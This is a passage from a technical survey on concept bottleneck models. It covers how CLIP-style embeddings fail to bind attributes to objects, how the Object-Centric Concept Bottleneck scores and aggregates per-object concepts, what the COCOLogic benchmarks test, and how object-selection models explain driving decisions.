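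Koishigarina and colleagues also found a simple correction that leaves CLIP unchanged. They multiplied every text embedding by a single learned matrix, which they trained with swapped captions as the wrong answers. Accuracy at choosing the correct CLEVR caption rose to 95%. On photographs, accuracy on a test of attributes rose only from 63% to 69%. The corrected model was also slightly worse at classifying single objects. A concept model that scores "red car" with unmodified CLIP may therefore do little better than guess between P and Q, but a correction or a purpose-trained probe could improve it.

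### Why the pairing is hard to read

In *How can embedding models bind concepts?* (2026), Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh explain these results by the geometry of the embeddings. They found that CLIP's embedding of a two-object scene is roughly the sum of one vector per object. Applied to P and Q, this gives:

f(P) ≈ u(red car) + u(blue van)

f(Q) ≈ u(blue car) + u(red van)

If u(red car) were u(red) + u(car), and likewise for the other objects, P and Q would have the same embedding, u(red) + u(car) + u(blue) + u(van), and would be indistinguishable. The binding information must therefore be in whatever an object's vector contains beyond the sum of its concept vectors. On rendered animals, sums of concept vectors accounted for up to 71% of the variance in CLIP's image embeddings, and sums of object vectors for up to 84%, so the part that can distinguish P from Q is fairly small.

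Uselis and colleagues also tested whether this extra part follows a general rule. They trained small networks to predict a scene's embedding from a list of its objects, then tested them on combinations missing from the training data. The predicted embeddings usually contained the right concepts, but for image encoders they contained the right objects in at most 20% of cases. Uselis and colleagues conclude that CLIP in effect memorises combinations one by one, which makes it hard for the image and text encoders to arrive at the same rule.

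Single-vector embeddings can avoid this limit. Uselis and colleagues trained models with CLIP's two-encoder design from scratch, and these learned to bind new combinations almost perfectly once the training data covered enough others. With 400 possible objects, the training data had to include about half of them, and with 2,500 or more, about 30%. But the models were small, and in the main experiments they received symbolic descriptions of scenes instead of pictures.

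Huang and colleagues measured how much binding information an encoder loses when it summarises a crowded image in one vector. They used DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on images without text, and pictures of 18 coloured shapes drawn from 64 possible combinations. Their measure is:

β = 1 − H(O | Z) / H(O)

Here H(O) is the uncertainty about the object code, in bits, and H(O | Z) is the uncertainty that remains once the representation Z is known. A value of 0% means Z carries no information about which objects are present, and 100% means Z fully determines which objects are present. Huang and colleagues estimated the remaining uncertainty from the errors of trained probes. They also calculated a version that removes whatever the feature code explains.

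| Representation | Probe | Binding information recovered | Recovered beyond the feature code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class token | Linear | 14.3% | 0.8% |
| Class token | Deep network | 48.5% | 42.4% |
| All patch tokens | Attention | 92.2% | 94.1% |

The linear result also limits any CBM that computes its concept scores linearly from the embedding and has a linear g, because such a model can extract no more than a linear probe could. In these images, a linear probe extracts almost nothing about the pairings. Koishigarina and colleagues' linear probes did much better, but they used CLIP, and either the scenes had few objects or the probe had to detect only one particular combination.

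The patch tokens retain nearly all the information, and the attention probe almost always gave the most weight to a patch on the object in question. Both findings support reading concepts from each object's region before the encoder's output is condensed into one vector. However, Huang and colleagues caution that a probe shows what can be decoded, not necessarily what the network uses.

Most of this evidence comes from synthetic images, but Huang and colleagues also tested photographs from Visual Genome, a dataset with detailed object annotations. They summarized each image by joining the class token to the average of the patch tokens. Across three encoders and two sets of attributes, this summary contained 40% to 47% of the binding information beyond the feature code. In rendered scenes, the share fell from 58.7% to 45.0% as they lowered the camera so that objects hid more of one another.

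### Information that the names do not express

The last step of the argument holds only if images with the same concepts get the same scores, which is rarely exactly true when scores are continuous. Vans are usually larger than cars, so P probably contains less red and more blue than Q, and its "red" score may be lower and its "blue" score higher. A label predictor could use these differences to tell the images apart.

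*Towards Compositionality in Concept Learning* (2024) gives some evidence that separate scores can predict joint concepts. A linear model predicted whether a joint concept such as "red sphere" applied from the scores for single concepts such as "red" and "sphere". With concept vectors averaged from labelled images, its mean average precision on CLEVR reached 0.971 out of 1. Such a result is evidence of binding only for images with several objects, because in an image with one object, "red" and "sphere" together already imply "red sphere".

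Even if continuous scores let a model answer correctly, they do not fix the explanation. In the example above, the model might give "blue" a positive weight because a large blue area suggests that the van is blue and the car is red. The explanation would then list "blue" as a reason for answering "red car". That would accurately describe the calculation, but a user could not tell from the word "blue" that the score also carried information about the size of the blue area. Researchers call this extra information concept leakage.

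The binding argument is therefore stronger for explanations than for predictions. A whole-image model may distinguish P from Q, but its explanation cannot show the difference unless its vocabulary has a reliable concept for "red car".

### Counts

Like a class label, a whole-image concept score does not count objects. Even a perfect list of joint concepts, such as "red car", would not distinguish one red car from two, so this problem is separate from binding. Huang and colleagues' object code has the same limit unless location is one of its features. Counts matter for classes such as "pair of pets" in COCOLogic, a benchmark that labels photographs by rules about their objects.

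Two high scores do not even establish that there are two objects. Mummani, Ketha and Ramaswamy (2024), in *Peter Parker or Spiderman?*, study this ambiguity in class labels. A classifier's top two labels may refer to two things in the picture or may be two guesses about one thing. Their test blacks out parts of the image:

1. Look for a set of regions whose removal cuts the first label's probability to at most 20% of its original value, while the second label keeps at least 80%.
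2. Look for a separate set of regions that does the reverse.
3. If both sets exist, the labels depend on different things.
4. If they do not, but removing one set of regions cuts both labels to 20% or less, the labels are competing guesses.

In one photograph, a network gave "baseball" a probability of 0.51 and "ballplayer" 0.48, and the test traced them to different regions. In another, it gave "Rhodesian ridgeback" 0.63 and "Labrador retriever" 0.16, and the test traced them to the same dog. Concept scores have the same ambiguity, since "car" and "van" may both be high because of one vehicle that looks like either. Mummani and colleagues demonstrate the method on selected ImageNet photographs, so it is unclear how often it would succeed on crowded scenes.

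### Small objects beside dominant ones

A whole-image list also loses information about small objects. With 16-pixel patches, an object 32 pixels square fills about four of the 1,600 patches in a 640-by-640 image, so it gets only 0.25% of the weight in an average over all the patch tokens.

*The SuperActivator Mechanism* (Goldberg, Stein and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of detecting whether a concept occurs in an image. It scored them by F1, which balances missed concepts against false alarms and is 1 at best. On COCO, with a large vision-language model, F1 was 0.57 using the class token, 0.67 using the average of all tokens and 0.83 using only the few tokens that responded most strongly to the concept. These results show that averaging can hide a signal that is clear in a few places, but they combine objects of all sizes, so they are indirect evidence about small ones. Using the strongest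 tokens requires no boxes, but it does not solve binding, because the strongest "red" token may lie on the van and the strongest "car" token on the car.

*Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2025) compares its method, TEXTER, with an earlier one, Text-To-Concept. Text-To-Concept translates a classifier's features for the whole image into CLIP's space and returns the descriptions that match best. TEXTER first finds the internal units that contributed most to one class, then generates an artificial image that activates them strongly. It looks for descriptions of that image instead of the original.

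For the comparison, Yamauchi and colleagues retrained the last layer of several classifiers on PASCAL VOC, whose photographs may contain several kinds of object. A classifier returned every class with a probability above 0.3, and both methods chose from a pool of 130 descriptions for each predicted class. In the two cases they illustrate, the results were:

| Class to explain | Text-To-Concept | TEXTER |
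|---|---|---|
| Person | Sedan shape, dashboard, steering wheel | Hairstyle, hair, facial expression |
| TV monitor | Ambient light sensor, swivel base, reclining feature | High definition display, flat screen, TV stand |

Text-To-Concept described the car around the person and, according to Yamauchi and colleagues, the furniture near the monitor. Part of this failure follows from the design. The method compares the whole image with the same pool of descriptions for every class, so it must return the same list for "person" and "car". The evidence that the list describes the dominant content comes from two examples.

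Yamauchi and colleagues also report scores for 100 images, and TEXTER did better than Text-To-Concept with all five classifiers. But these scores measure how well the descriptions match TEXTER's own artificial images, which favours TEXTER. They also cover only the highest-scoring class in each photograph, so they provide little evidence about the less prominent objects.

A CBM is less prone to this failure because each class has its own weights. "Dashboard" may score highly in the photograph and still contribute nothing to "person". But if "hair" scores low because the person is small, no choice of weights will restore the missing evidence. TEXTER does not explain individual objects either. "Hair" describes what the classifier associates with people, and in a photograph of three people it would not show which of them led to the label.

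### When a whole-image explanation is enough

Huang and colleagues' two codes suggest that a whole-image list can contain everything needed to predict the label if the label depends only on which features are present, and not on how they combine or how often they occur. This always holds when the image shows a single object, as in the bird photographs that Koh and colleagues used.

Many scene labels also meet the criterion. "Desert" depends on sand, dunes and a lack of vegetation, which are properties of the whole view, and cutting the picture into boxes could make them harder to recognise. "Kitchen" depends more on objects, but a sink and a stove are usually enough to identify one, whatever their colours. *Object-Centric Concept-Bottlenecks* notes that earlier CBM research mostly used tasks like these, where success depended largely on detecting whether one type of object was present. Whole-image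 concepts were a reasonable choice for those tasks.

Even when a label depends only on which concepts are present, small objects can be a problem because their concepts may get low scores. Users may also want to trace a concept score used for the label back to the object that produced it. A high score for "wheel" is enough for the label "contains a vehicle", but someone checking that label may need to know whether the wheel belongs to a car or a pram.

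## From object concepts to an image label: the Object-Centric Concept Bottleneck

The Object-Centric Concept Bottleneck (OCB), which David Steinmann and three colleagues presented at NeurIPS in 2025, scores concepts for each object separately and still returns a label for the whole image. A user can therefore see whether a high "wheel" score came from a car or a pram. OCB works on ordinary photographs, whereas earlier bottleneck models with explicit objects worked only on synthetic images, according to *Object-Centric Concept-Bottlenecks*. OCB finds objects, gives each one a list of concept scores, combines the lists and passes the result to a linear predictor. Only the predictor needs training, because the other parts are existing models.

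### From boxes to concept scores

OCB can take its boxes from either of two models. Mask R-CNN, the detector for which He and colleagues developed RoIAlign, learned from COCO's annotations and finds objects of COCO's categories. Segment Anything (SAM) outlines regions of any kind without naming them. OCB prompts it with a grid of 16 points per image. Both models return some poor or repeated boxes, so OCB filters them:

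1. Remove boxes that cover too little or too much of the image.
2. Remove boxes with low certainty. For SAM, certainty is a stability score, which is high if the outline barely changes when the cut-off for drawing it moves.
3. Apply non-maximum suppression to the rest, using certainty as the score.
4. Keep at most the k boxes with the highest certainty.

| | Mask R-CNN | SAM |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest box, as a share of the image | 1% | 2% |
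| Largest box, as a share of the image | 85% | 85% |
| Lowest certainty | 0.2 | 0.94 |
| Highest IoU with a box already kept | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In a photograph of 640 by 480 pixels, the minimum size of 1% of the area is 3,072 pixels, or a square about 55 pixels wide, so the 32-pixel object used as an example earlier would not get a crop. The IoU filter is stricter than the one inside the detector. If two 100-by-100-pixel boxes are offset sideways, it keeps both only when the offset is more than about 33 pixels. Unlike the final step of Fast R-CNN, the filter ignores categories, so it can delete one of two different objects that overlap heavily.

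OCB then computes concept scores for a crop of each remaining box and for the whole image. If fewer than k boxes remain, it uses zeros for the missing boxes' scores.

The scores come from SpLiCE (sparse linear concept embeddings), a method by Bhalla and colleagues. SpLiCE approximates the CLIP embedding of a picture by a weighted sum of word vectors and uses the weights as concept scores. Its vocabulary is large and does not depend on the task. A penalty on the weights sets most of them to zero, which leaves a short list of words for each picture. Because SpLiCE fits the weights together to match one embedding, a high weight for "truck" can lower the weight for "van", which would not happen if the similarity between the picture and each word were measured separately.

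The detector therefore supplies only each object's position and the confidence score used to filter and rank it. OCB does not compute concepts from Mask R-CNN's RoI-aligned features, and it discards the detector's category. If Mask R-CNN labels a box "car", the "car" score that reaches the predictor still comes from CLIP's encoding of the crop. If the detector and CLIP disagree about an object, the explanation would not show it.

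For one of the paper's examples, a photograph of a dinner table, SpLiCE returned "dinner", "broccoli", "plated", "seafood" and "vegetarian" from the whole image. The crops added "wine", "fork" and "cutlery", but also "patent" and "rhinestone", which have no obvious connection with the objects. According to the paper, crops sometimes produce noisy concepts, especially when the object is small. In another photograph, the whole-image list already contained "pelican", but only the crops showed that there were two pelicans.

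### Five ways to combine the scores

A linear predictor needs a fixed-length input, but the number of objects varies between images, so the concept scores have to be combined. The OCB paper tests five aggregation rules. Here, a view is either the whole image or one crop, c_jl is the score of concept l in view j, and a_l is the combined score for concept l.

- Concat places the lists of all views end to end, without combining any scores.
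- Sum adds the scores of each concept: a_l = Σ_j c_jl.
- Max keeps the highest score of each concept: a_l = max_j c_jl.
- Count gives the number of views in which the concept's score is not zero.
- Sum + count passes on both numbers for each concept.

Suppose OCB finds both vehicles in image P, which shows a red car and a blue van. With invented scores and a vocabulary of four words, the rules give:

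| | red | blue | car | van |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Crop of the car | 0.5 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Crop of the van | 0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| **Sum** | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| **Max** | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| **Count** | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| **Sum + count** | 0.7 and 2 | 0.7 and 2 | 1.0 and 3 | 0.8 and 2 |
| **Concat** | 0.2, 0.5, 0 | 0.3, 0, 0.4 | 0.3, 0.6, 0.1 | 0.3, 0, 0.5 |

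The count for "car" is 3, although there is only one car. The whole image adds one, and the van's crop adds another because its "car" score of 0.1 is not zero. Count is therefore only a rough guide to the number of objects.

Concat keeps everything but makes the predictor's input much longer. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words and seven objects, the predictor would receive 80,000 numbers, compared with 10,000 for sum, max or count and 20,000 for sum + count.

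### Which object gets the credit

The linear predictor works as in any other CBM, but on the combined scores:

score(y) = b_y + Σ_l w_yl·a_l

Under sum, a_l is itself a sum over views, so the class score splits exactly into one part per view:

contribution of object i = Σ_l w_yl·c_il

For each concept, an object contributes its score multiplied by the class's weight. Under max, only the view with the highest score for a concept contributes to that concept. Under count, every view with a non-zero score contributes the full weight.

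Suppose the class "contains a red car" has a weight of 2 for "red", 3 for "car" and 0 for the other two concepts. Training would produce different weights for each rule, but using the same weights makes the rules easier to compare.

| Credit for "contains a red car" | Sum | Max | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 1.3 | 0 | 5 |
| Crop of the car | 2.8 | 2.8 | 5 |
| Crop of the van | 0.3 | 0 | 3 |
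| Total | 4.4 | 2.8 | 13 |

Under max, an object's credit can differ from how much the class score would fall without that object. Suppose a photograph shows two red cars whose crops score 0.50 and 0.45 on "red". The first car gets all the credit, 2 × 0.50 = 1.0, and the second gets none. But deleting the first car's list would lower the class score by only 0.1, because the second car's score would take its place. Under sum, deleting an object's list always lowers the class score by the object's credit.

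Traceability, the ability to tell which object supplied a score used for the label, therefore depends on what the software stores. *Object-Centric Concept-Bottlenecks* warns that after aggregation "the ability to clearly map concepts back to individual objects may be lost", because when two objects have overlapping concepts, it becomes unclear which of them a concept refers to. It says that only concat retains full traceability. But according to the paper's project page, users can trace both the scores and their relevance back to the objects.

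Both statements can be correct. Someone who sees only the combined "red" score of 0.7 cannot tell which vehicle it came from. But OCB computes a separate list of scores for each object before adding them, and anyone who keeps those lists can work out exactly how much each object contributed, even when two objects share a concept. Keeping the lists takes little storage because most of the scores are zeros. Concat is not necessary for this purpose, and it also has the disadvantage of giving "red" a different weight in each position of the input, so the same crop could count for more or less depending on how its detection confidence ranked.

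The whole-image view limits traceability under every rule. In the example, it contributes 1.3 of the 4.4 points under the sum rule, and we can't divide that share between the car and the van. Leaving out the whole image would solve this problem but reduce accuracy. On PASCAL VOC, OCB scored 85.75 with both kinds of view, 82.42 with the whole image alone and 77.48 with the crops alone.

### The pairing of colour and vehicle

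Knowing which object supplied a score does not mean that the predictor uses the pairing of colour and vehicle. Compare P with image Q, which shows a blue car and a red van, and suppose every crop gets a score of exactly 1 for each concept that applies and 0 for the rest:

| | red | blue | car | van |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P, red car | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| P, blue van | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Sum for P | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
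| Q, blue car | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Q, red van | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Sum for Q | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

P and Q give the same results under sum, max, count and sum + count. If their whole-image scores also match, the earlier binding argument applies, and no predictor can distinguish them.

A credit table could hide this failure. With the weights above, P's red car gets 2 + 3 = 5 points, and its van gets none. A user might conclude that the model recognised a red car. In Q, the blue car gets 3 points for "car" and the red van gets 2 for "red", so the total is again 5. The credits correctly show where the scores came from, but the model gives the same label when the colours are swapped.

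Concat preserves the pairing in its input because each crop has its own part of the list. Whether a linear predictor can use the pairing depends on the order of the crops. Let R₁, B₁, C₁ and V₁ be the weights for "red", "blue", "car" and "van" in the first crop, and R₂, B₂, C₂ and V₂ the weights in the second. The constant and the whole-image part are the same for P and Q, so we can leave them out.

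| Image and order | Class score |
|---|---|
| P, car first | R₁ + C₁ + B₂ + V₂ |
| P, van first | B₁ + V₁ + R₂ + C₂ |
| Q, car first | B₁ + C₁ + R₂ + V₂ |
| Q, van first | R₁ + V₁ + B₂ + C₂ |

P's two scores add up to the sum of all eight weights, and so do Q's. Suppose the model answers "yes" when the score is above a threshold t. It is right in all four cases only if both of P's scores are above t and both of Q's are at or below t. P's total would then be more than 2t, and Q's would be at most 2t. But the totals are equal, so no choice of weights and threshold can get all four cases right.

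The model can still classify three of the four cases correctly. If R₁ and V₁ are 1 and all the other weights are 0, the four scores are 1, 1, 0 and 2. A threshold of 0.5 then misclassifies only Q with the van first. If all four cases were equally common, this model would reach 75% accuracy without having learned to recognize a red car.

The derivation assumes that either vehicle may come first. If cars always came before vans, a positive weight on R₁ alone would separate P from Q. OCB sorts objects by the detector's confidence, which could favour large or familiar objects but does not guarantee that cars come before vans.

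### Adding the pairing back

One remedy is to add "red car" to the vocabulary and score it on every crop. If the crop scores are combined by sum or max, the red car in P then contributes a score that no object in Q does. Crops should also make joint concepts more reliable, since CLIP matched colours to shapes far better in Lewis and colleagues' pictures of one object than in their pictures of two. However, a crop may still contain part of a neighbouring object, and the vocabulary has to include the right combinations.

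Another remedy is to apply a non-linear step to each object's scores before aggregation. The simplest such step is to multiply the object's "red" and "car" scores. For P, this gives 1 × 1 = 1 for the car and 0 × 0 = 0 for the van, so the sum is 1. For Q, it gives 0 × 1 = 0 for the car and 1 × 0 = 0 for the van, so the sum is 0. A linear predictor can separate these sums, and the explanation can include "red and car, from this box".

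The step has to come before the scores of different objects are added. *LogicCBMs* (2025) describes a layer that applies soft versions of logical operations, such as AND, to pairs of concept scores. With such a layer, "red AND car" would be true for both P and Q if the layer were applied to each image's summed scores, but only for P if it were applied to each crop's scores.

A vocabulary of 10,000 words has about 50 million possible pairs, so a model has to select some of them. In the experiments for *LogicCBMs*, random pairings performed as well as learned ones. This means selection takes little computation, but it also suggests that a pair can be useful to a model even if a person wouldn't choose it to explain the label.

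A non-linear predictor on top of concat could also learn the pairing, because concat keeps the crops separate. But users would lose the readable weights, and the predictor would have to learn that a red car counts equally in every position.

### Accuracy with and without objects

OCB was compared with whole-image models on five tasks. Three are multi-label tasks (PASCAL VOC, COCO with its ordinary categories, and COCO with broader super-categories), scored by mean average precision (mAP), which here is high when a model ranks the images that contain a category above those that do not. In SUN397, the model identifies the type of scene, such as "mountain", and is scored by ordinary accuracy. In COCOLogic, a dataset created for this work, the model assigns each photograph to one of ten classes defined by rules about the objects in it. The score is balanced accuracy, the average of the ten classes'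 accuracies.

| Model | VOC | COCO, super-categories | COCO, categories | SUN397 | COCOLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-image CBM | 82.42 | 84.73 | 59.19 | 74.79 | 58.84 |
| Whole-image CBM, equal capacity | 82.90 | 86.31 | 61.70 | 74.85 | 60.01 |
| OCB with SAM | 84.37 | 86.91 | 63.33 | 75.13 | 62.42 |
| OCB with Mask R-CNN | 85.75 | 87.33 | 64.12 | 75.28 | 68.84 |
| CLIP with a small neural network | 89.60 | 89.67 | 68.20 | 79.62 | 65.95 |

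OCB encodes several views, so it has more non-zero concepts than the whole-image CBM, and this alone could make it more accurate. The "equal capacity" model controls for this difference. It is a whole-image CBM with SpLiCE's penalty lowered from 0.25 to 0.20, which gives it about as many non-zero concepts as OCB. On COCO, the extra concepts account for about half of OCB's gain with categories and about 60% with super-categories. On VOC and COCOLogic, they account for less than 15%.

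The last row of the table shows a model with no concept layer, which feeds CLIP's embedding of the whole image to a two-layer neural network. The paper treats this model as an upper bound for what CLIP's whole-image features can support. OCB scores 2 to 4 points below it on four tasks. On COCOLogic, OCB with Mask R-CNN scores almost 3 points above it, which is possible because the crops provide information that the whole-image embedding lacks.

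The paper also compares OCB with the Coarse-to-Fine CBM, which divides images into patches instead of objects. Without the sparsity penalty, OCB scored 68.63 on COCOLogic and the patch model scored 65.81. On SUN397, the reported scores are 89.60 for OCB and 70.12 for the patch model. The 89.60 is doubtful because it is 14 points above OCB's result in the main comparison and 10 points above the supposed upper bound.

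### The effect of aggregation and the number of objects

No aggregation rule was best on every task. With up to seven objects from Mask R-CNN, the scores were:

| Rule | VOC | COCO, super-categories | COCO, categories | SUN397 | COCOLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concat | 82.60 | 87.18 | 63.39 | 74.32 | 62.16 |
| Sum | 82.98 | 87.15 | 63.61 | 73.65 | 65.44 |
| Max | 83.30 | 87.28 | 63.91 | 74.02 | 65.33 |
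| Count | 85.59 | 87.06 | 63.08 | 68.88 | 59.82 |
| Sum + count | 85.67 | 87.16 | 63.23 | 69.32 | 60.16 |

Max has the best average accuracy and sum is close behind, so choosing sum for its exact division of credit sacrifices little accuracy. Concat usually does slightly worse, which the designers attribute to the larger number of weights the predictor has to learn.

On SUN397, every rule in this table scores below the whole-image CBM's 74.79. OCB's small advantage on that task in the main comparison depends on using fewer objects. Using fewer objects plausibly helps with scenes because a crop of a hiker adds little information to a picture of a mountain.

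The paper concludes that more objects tend to improve performance on object-based tasks, in particular on VOC. Its detailed results show that on VOC this is true only of the two rules that count:

| Rule | VOC, 1 object | VOC, 3 objects | VOC, 10 objects | COCOLogic, 1 object | COCOLogic, 3 objects | COCOLogic, 10 objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concat | 84.04 | 83.27 | 82.41 | 65.27 | 66.32 | 60.18 |
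| Sum | 84.15 | 83.28 | 83.11 | 67.77 | 68.84 | 65.40 |
| Max | 84.28 | 83.77 | 83.34 | 64.31 | 68.67 | 65.23 |
| Count | 84.96 | 85.66 | 85.51 | 67.42 | 61.97 | 61.34 |
| Sum + count | 85.07 | 85.75 | 85.59 | 67.37 | 61.83 | 61.38 |

VOC's labels record only whether a category is present, so a need for counting cannot explain the count variants' advantage. They may do better because count gives a weak but correct score the same value as a strong one. The designers suspect that the same property leads to overfitting on COCOLogic and SUN397, meaning that the predictor learns chance patterns in the training images. On COCO itself, all five rules did better with ten objects than with one.

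Much of OCB's gain on COCOLogic comes from a single crop. Adding only the most certain box raised the score from 58.84 to 67.77 with sum aggregation, almost nine of the ten points that OCB gained in total. A model with one box still has the whole-image scores, but it has no second detected object to compare with the first, so its gain is weak evidence that OCB reasons about several objects.

Small objects also contributed to the score. Lowering the minimum box size from 5% of the image to 0.5% raised the score from 62.32 to 64.34 on COCO's categories and from 84.62 to 85.87 on VOC. The score fell slightly on SUN397, from 75.61 to 75.24.

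### What COCOLogic tests

COCOLogic's labels come from COCO's object annotations. A photograph belongs to the dataset only if it satisfies exactly one of these ten rules:

| Class | Rule | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous Pairs | Either cat or dog, and either bicycle or motorcycle | 36 |
| Pair of Pets | Exactly two of the categories cat, dog and bird | 56 |
| Rural Animal Scene | Cow, horse or sheep, and no person | 2,965 |
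| Leash vs Licence | Either dog or car | 4,188 |
| Animal Meets Traffic | Horse, cow or sheep, and car, bus or traffic light | 24 |
| Occupied Interior | Couch or chair, and at least one person | 8,252 |
| Empty Seat | Couch or chair, and no person | 4,954 |
| Odd Ride Out | Exactly one of the categories bicycle, motorcycle, car and bus | 3,570 |
| Personal Transport | Person, and either bicycle or car | 279 |
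| Breakfast Guests | Bowl, and dog, cat, horse, cow or sheep | 169 |

"Either" means one of the two but not both. The paper describes some of these rules as counting constraints, but they count categories, not objects, so a dog with three cats is a "Pair of Pets" and two dogs are not. Fifteen yes-or-no answers, one for each category in the table, determine the label of any image in the dataset.

COCOLogic therefore does not test binding. None of its rules involves a colour, a material or any other property that could be assigned to the wrong object. By the criterion in the previous section, a perfect whole-image list of categories would be enough. The rules require reliably detecting whether each category is present or absent, and combining the results. Some of these combinations are difficult for a linear predictor, since no weighted sum of "dog" and "car" is high when exactly one is present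 and low when both or neither are.

The class sizes also make the scores less certain than they look. Balanced accuracy gives the 24 images of "Animal Meets Traffic" as much influence as the 8,252 of "Occupied Interior". If five of the 24 were test images, one more correct answer would raise the overall score by 2 points. The paper reports a standard deviation of 0.11 for OCB's 68.84, but this measures only variation between five training runs, not the uncertainty from having so few test images in some classes.

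Mask R-CNN has an advantage on this benchmark because it was trained to find objects on the same annotations that define the labels. The paper states that its evaluations use no object-level supervision, which is true of the parts that OCB trains, but the detector's own training used a great deal of it. OCB discards the detector's category names, but the boxes still reflect COCO's categories because Mask R-CNN mostly detects objects that belong to them. With SAM, which has no list of categories, the gain over the whole-image CBM falls from 10.0 points to 3.6, and the gain over the equal-capacity model is only 2.4. Some of the drop may be due to other features of SAM, such as its tendency to outline parts of objects.

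It is also unclear how much it matters that the crops show objects. Any crop shows CLIP part of the picture at a larger size, which could reveal details that it misses in the whole image. A direct test would replace the detected boxes with random boxes of the same number and sizes, but the paper reports no such control. The equal-capacity model cannot serve as one because it gets more words from the same whole-image embedding, without a closer view. The patch model comes closer to this control, and on COCOLogic it was within 3 points of OCB without detecting any objects. But it also differs from OCB in other ways, so the comparison cannot isolate the value of object boxes.

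### A harder version of the benchmark

The same four researchers later revised the benchmark in *COCOLogic-V2* (Steinmann, Wüst and colleagues, 2026). They criticise the original for its uneven classes and for shortcuts that come from allowing only one label per image. For example, they say a bowl alone is enough to predict "Breakfast Guests". The new version is multi-label and includes rules that do count objects, such as "exactly three bowls or exactly three cups" and "more cars than trucks, with at least one of each".

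It also marks near-boundary images, which just fail a rule. "Double Serving", for example, requires exactly two of the categories bottle, cup and pizza, so pictures with only one or all three are near the boundary. The table below gives balanced accuracy for all images, averaged over the ten rules, and accuracy for the near-boundary images. Guessing would give 50% on both.

| Source of the concepts | Linear predictor, all images | Linear predictor, near-boundary | Neural network, all images | Neural network, near-boundary |
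|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO's own annotations | 94.0 | 44.1 | 99.6 | 94.3 |
| Mask R-CNN's detections | 88.8 | 42.0 | 92.1 | 48.5 |
| OCB | 85.8 | 31.2 | 86.2 | 31.3 |
| CLIP-based CBM | 84.7 | 28.1 | 86.5 | 27.1 |

Even with perfect concepts, a linear predictor gets fewer than half of the near-boundary images right. Steinmann and colleagues report that it fails on rules that require exactly one of two things or an exact number. A small neural network given the same concepts solves almost all of them, so these failures come from the linear predictor.

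OCB's problem is different, because replacing its linear predictor with a neural network barely helps. It accepts more than two thirds of the near-boundary images, so it mostly responds to the presence of the relevant objects and misses the exact rule. Having several crops also gives it little advantage on the counting rules, which Steinmann and colleagues attribute to noise in the concept scores. Its lead over the CLIP-based CBM is only 1.1 points with a linear predictor and disappears with a neural network. These results are not directly comparable with the original ones, partly because OCB's vocabulary here consists of COCO's category names. Like the original, the new version has no rules about colours or other attributes, so it does not test binding.

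With both predictors, Mask R-CNN's detections give higher accuracy than OCB, so the category names that OCB discards were more useful here than CLIP's scores for the crops. The detector has an advantage because the rules use only categories it learned to recognise. Its categories would not help with concepts such as "red" or "striped".

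## Classifiers built on region features and slots

OCB describes each object by a crop and takes its concept scores from CLIP without training them. Other object-based classifiers take object features from a detector's feature map or from slots, and they usually learn their concepts from labelled examples. Both differences matter for explanations, because if a model merges the features of several objects, its concepts may no longer belong to any one of them, and if it learns concepts and labels together, a concept may come to mean something other than its name.

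### Selecting the objects behind a driving action

Xu, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Object-induced Action Decision for Autonomous Vehicles*, built a model that selects the few objects in a camera image that matter for the driving decision, such as a red light or a pedestrian, and returns both actions and explanations. The four actions are moving forward, stopping or slowing down, going left, and going right, and several may be possible at once. The 21 explanations are fixed phrases, such as "traffic light is green" and "obstacle: person".

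The training data, called BDD-OIA, consist of 22,924 five-second driving clips. Xu and colleagues chose clips with at least five pedestrians or riders and more than five vehicles, and paid workers labelled the actions and explanations. The model uses only the last frame of each clip:

1. A Faster R-CNN detector, already trained on driving images, computes a feature map and proposes objects.
2. For each proposed object, the model takes a 7-by-7 grid of features with 2,048 channels.
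3. A global module condenses the feature map of the whole scene into a 7-by-7 grid with 256 channels. The model attaches this grid to every object's features.
4. A selector gives each object a score, and the model keeps the ten objects with the highest scores.
5. The model condenses the features of these ten objects into one vector and computes all actions and explanations from it.

Nobody labelled which objects matter, so the selector learns this from errors in the final outputs. Training minimises the action error plus λ times the explanation error. Training on explanations also helped the model learn the actions. Action F1 rose from 0.675 with λ = 0, which leaves explanations out of training, to 0.734 with λ = 1. For going left, a rare action, F1 rose from 0.419 to 0.630.

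### Explanations that belong to no particular object

After the fifth step, an explanation can no longer be traced to a specific object. If the model returns "obstacle: person" and three of the ten boxes contain pedestrians, the output does not show which box is relevant. The model also selects the same ten boxes for all four actions, so a user cannot tell which boxes led to "stop" and which ruled out a left turn.

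The model is also not a CBM, because it computes actions and explanations in parallel from the same vector. Overwriting the explanation "traffic light is red" would leave the action unchanged, and the model could return "move forward" together with a reason to stop.

Xu and colleagues also trained versions with some of the features removed or with randomly chosen objects:

| Features used | F1, actions | F1, explanations |
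|---|---|---|
| Objects only | 0.605 | 0.351 |
| Scene only | 0.704 | 0.419 |
| Scene and ten random objects | 0.709 | 0.413 |
| Scene and five selected objects | 0.720 | 0.416 |
| Scene and ten selected objects | 0.734 | 0.422 |

Selecting the right objects improves the actions somewhat but hardly affects the explanations. The model that uses only the scene produces explanations about as good as the full model's, and Xu and colleagues conclude that explanations benefit mostly from context. One reason may be that many of the 21 phrases do not refer to an object with a bounding box. For example, "road is clear" and "no lane on the left" describe what is missing.

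Dong, Chen and colleagues make a similar criticism in *Development and testing of an image transformer for explainable autonomous driving systems* (2021). They point out that a detector learns to ignore background, although lane markings and free road are essential for driving. In their tests on BDD-OIA, models that used the whole image predicted both actions and explanations better than models restricted to proposed regions. However, their region models had no scene features at all, so the comparison does not rule out that adding object features to scene features would help.

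### Later models for the same driving scenes

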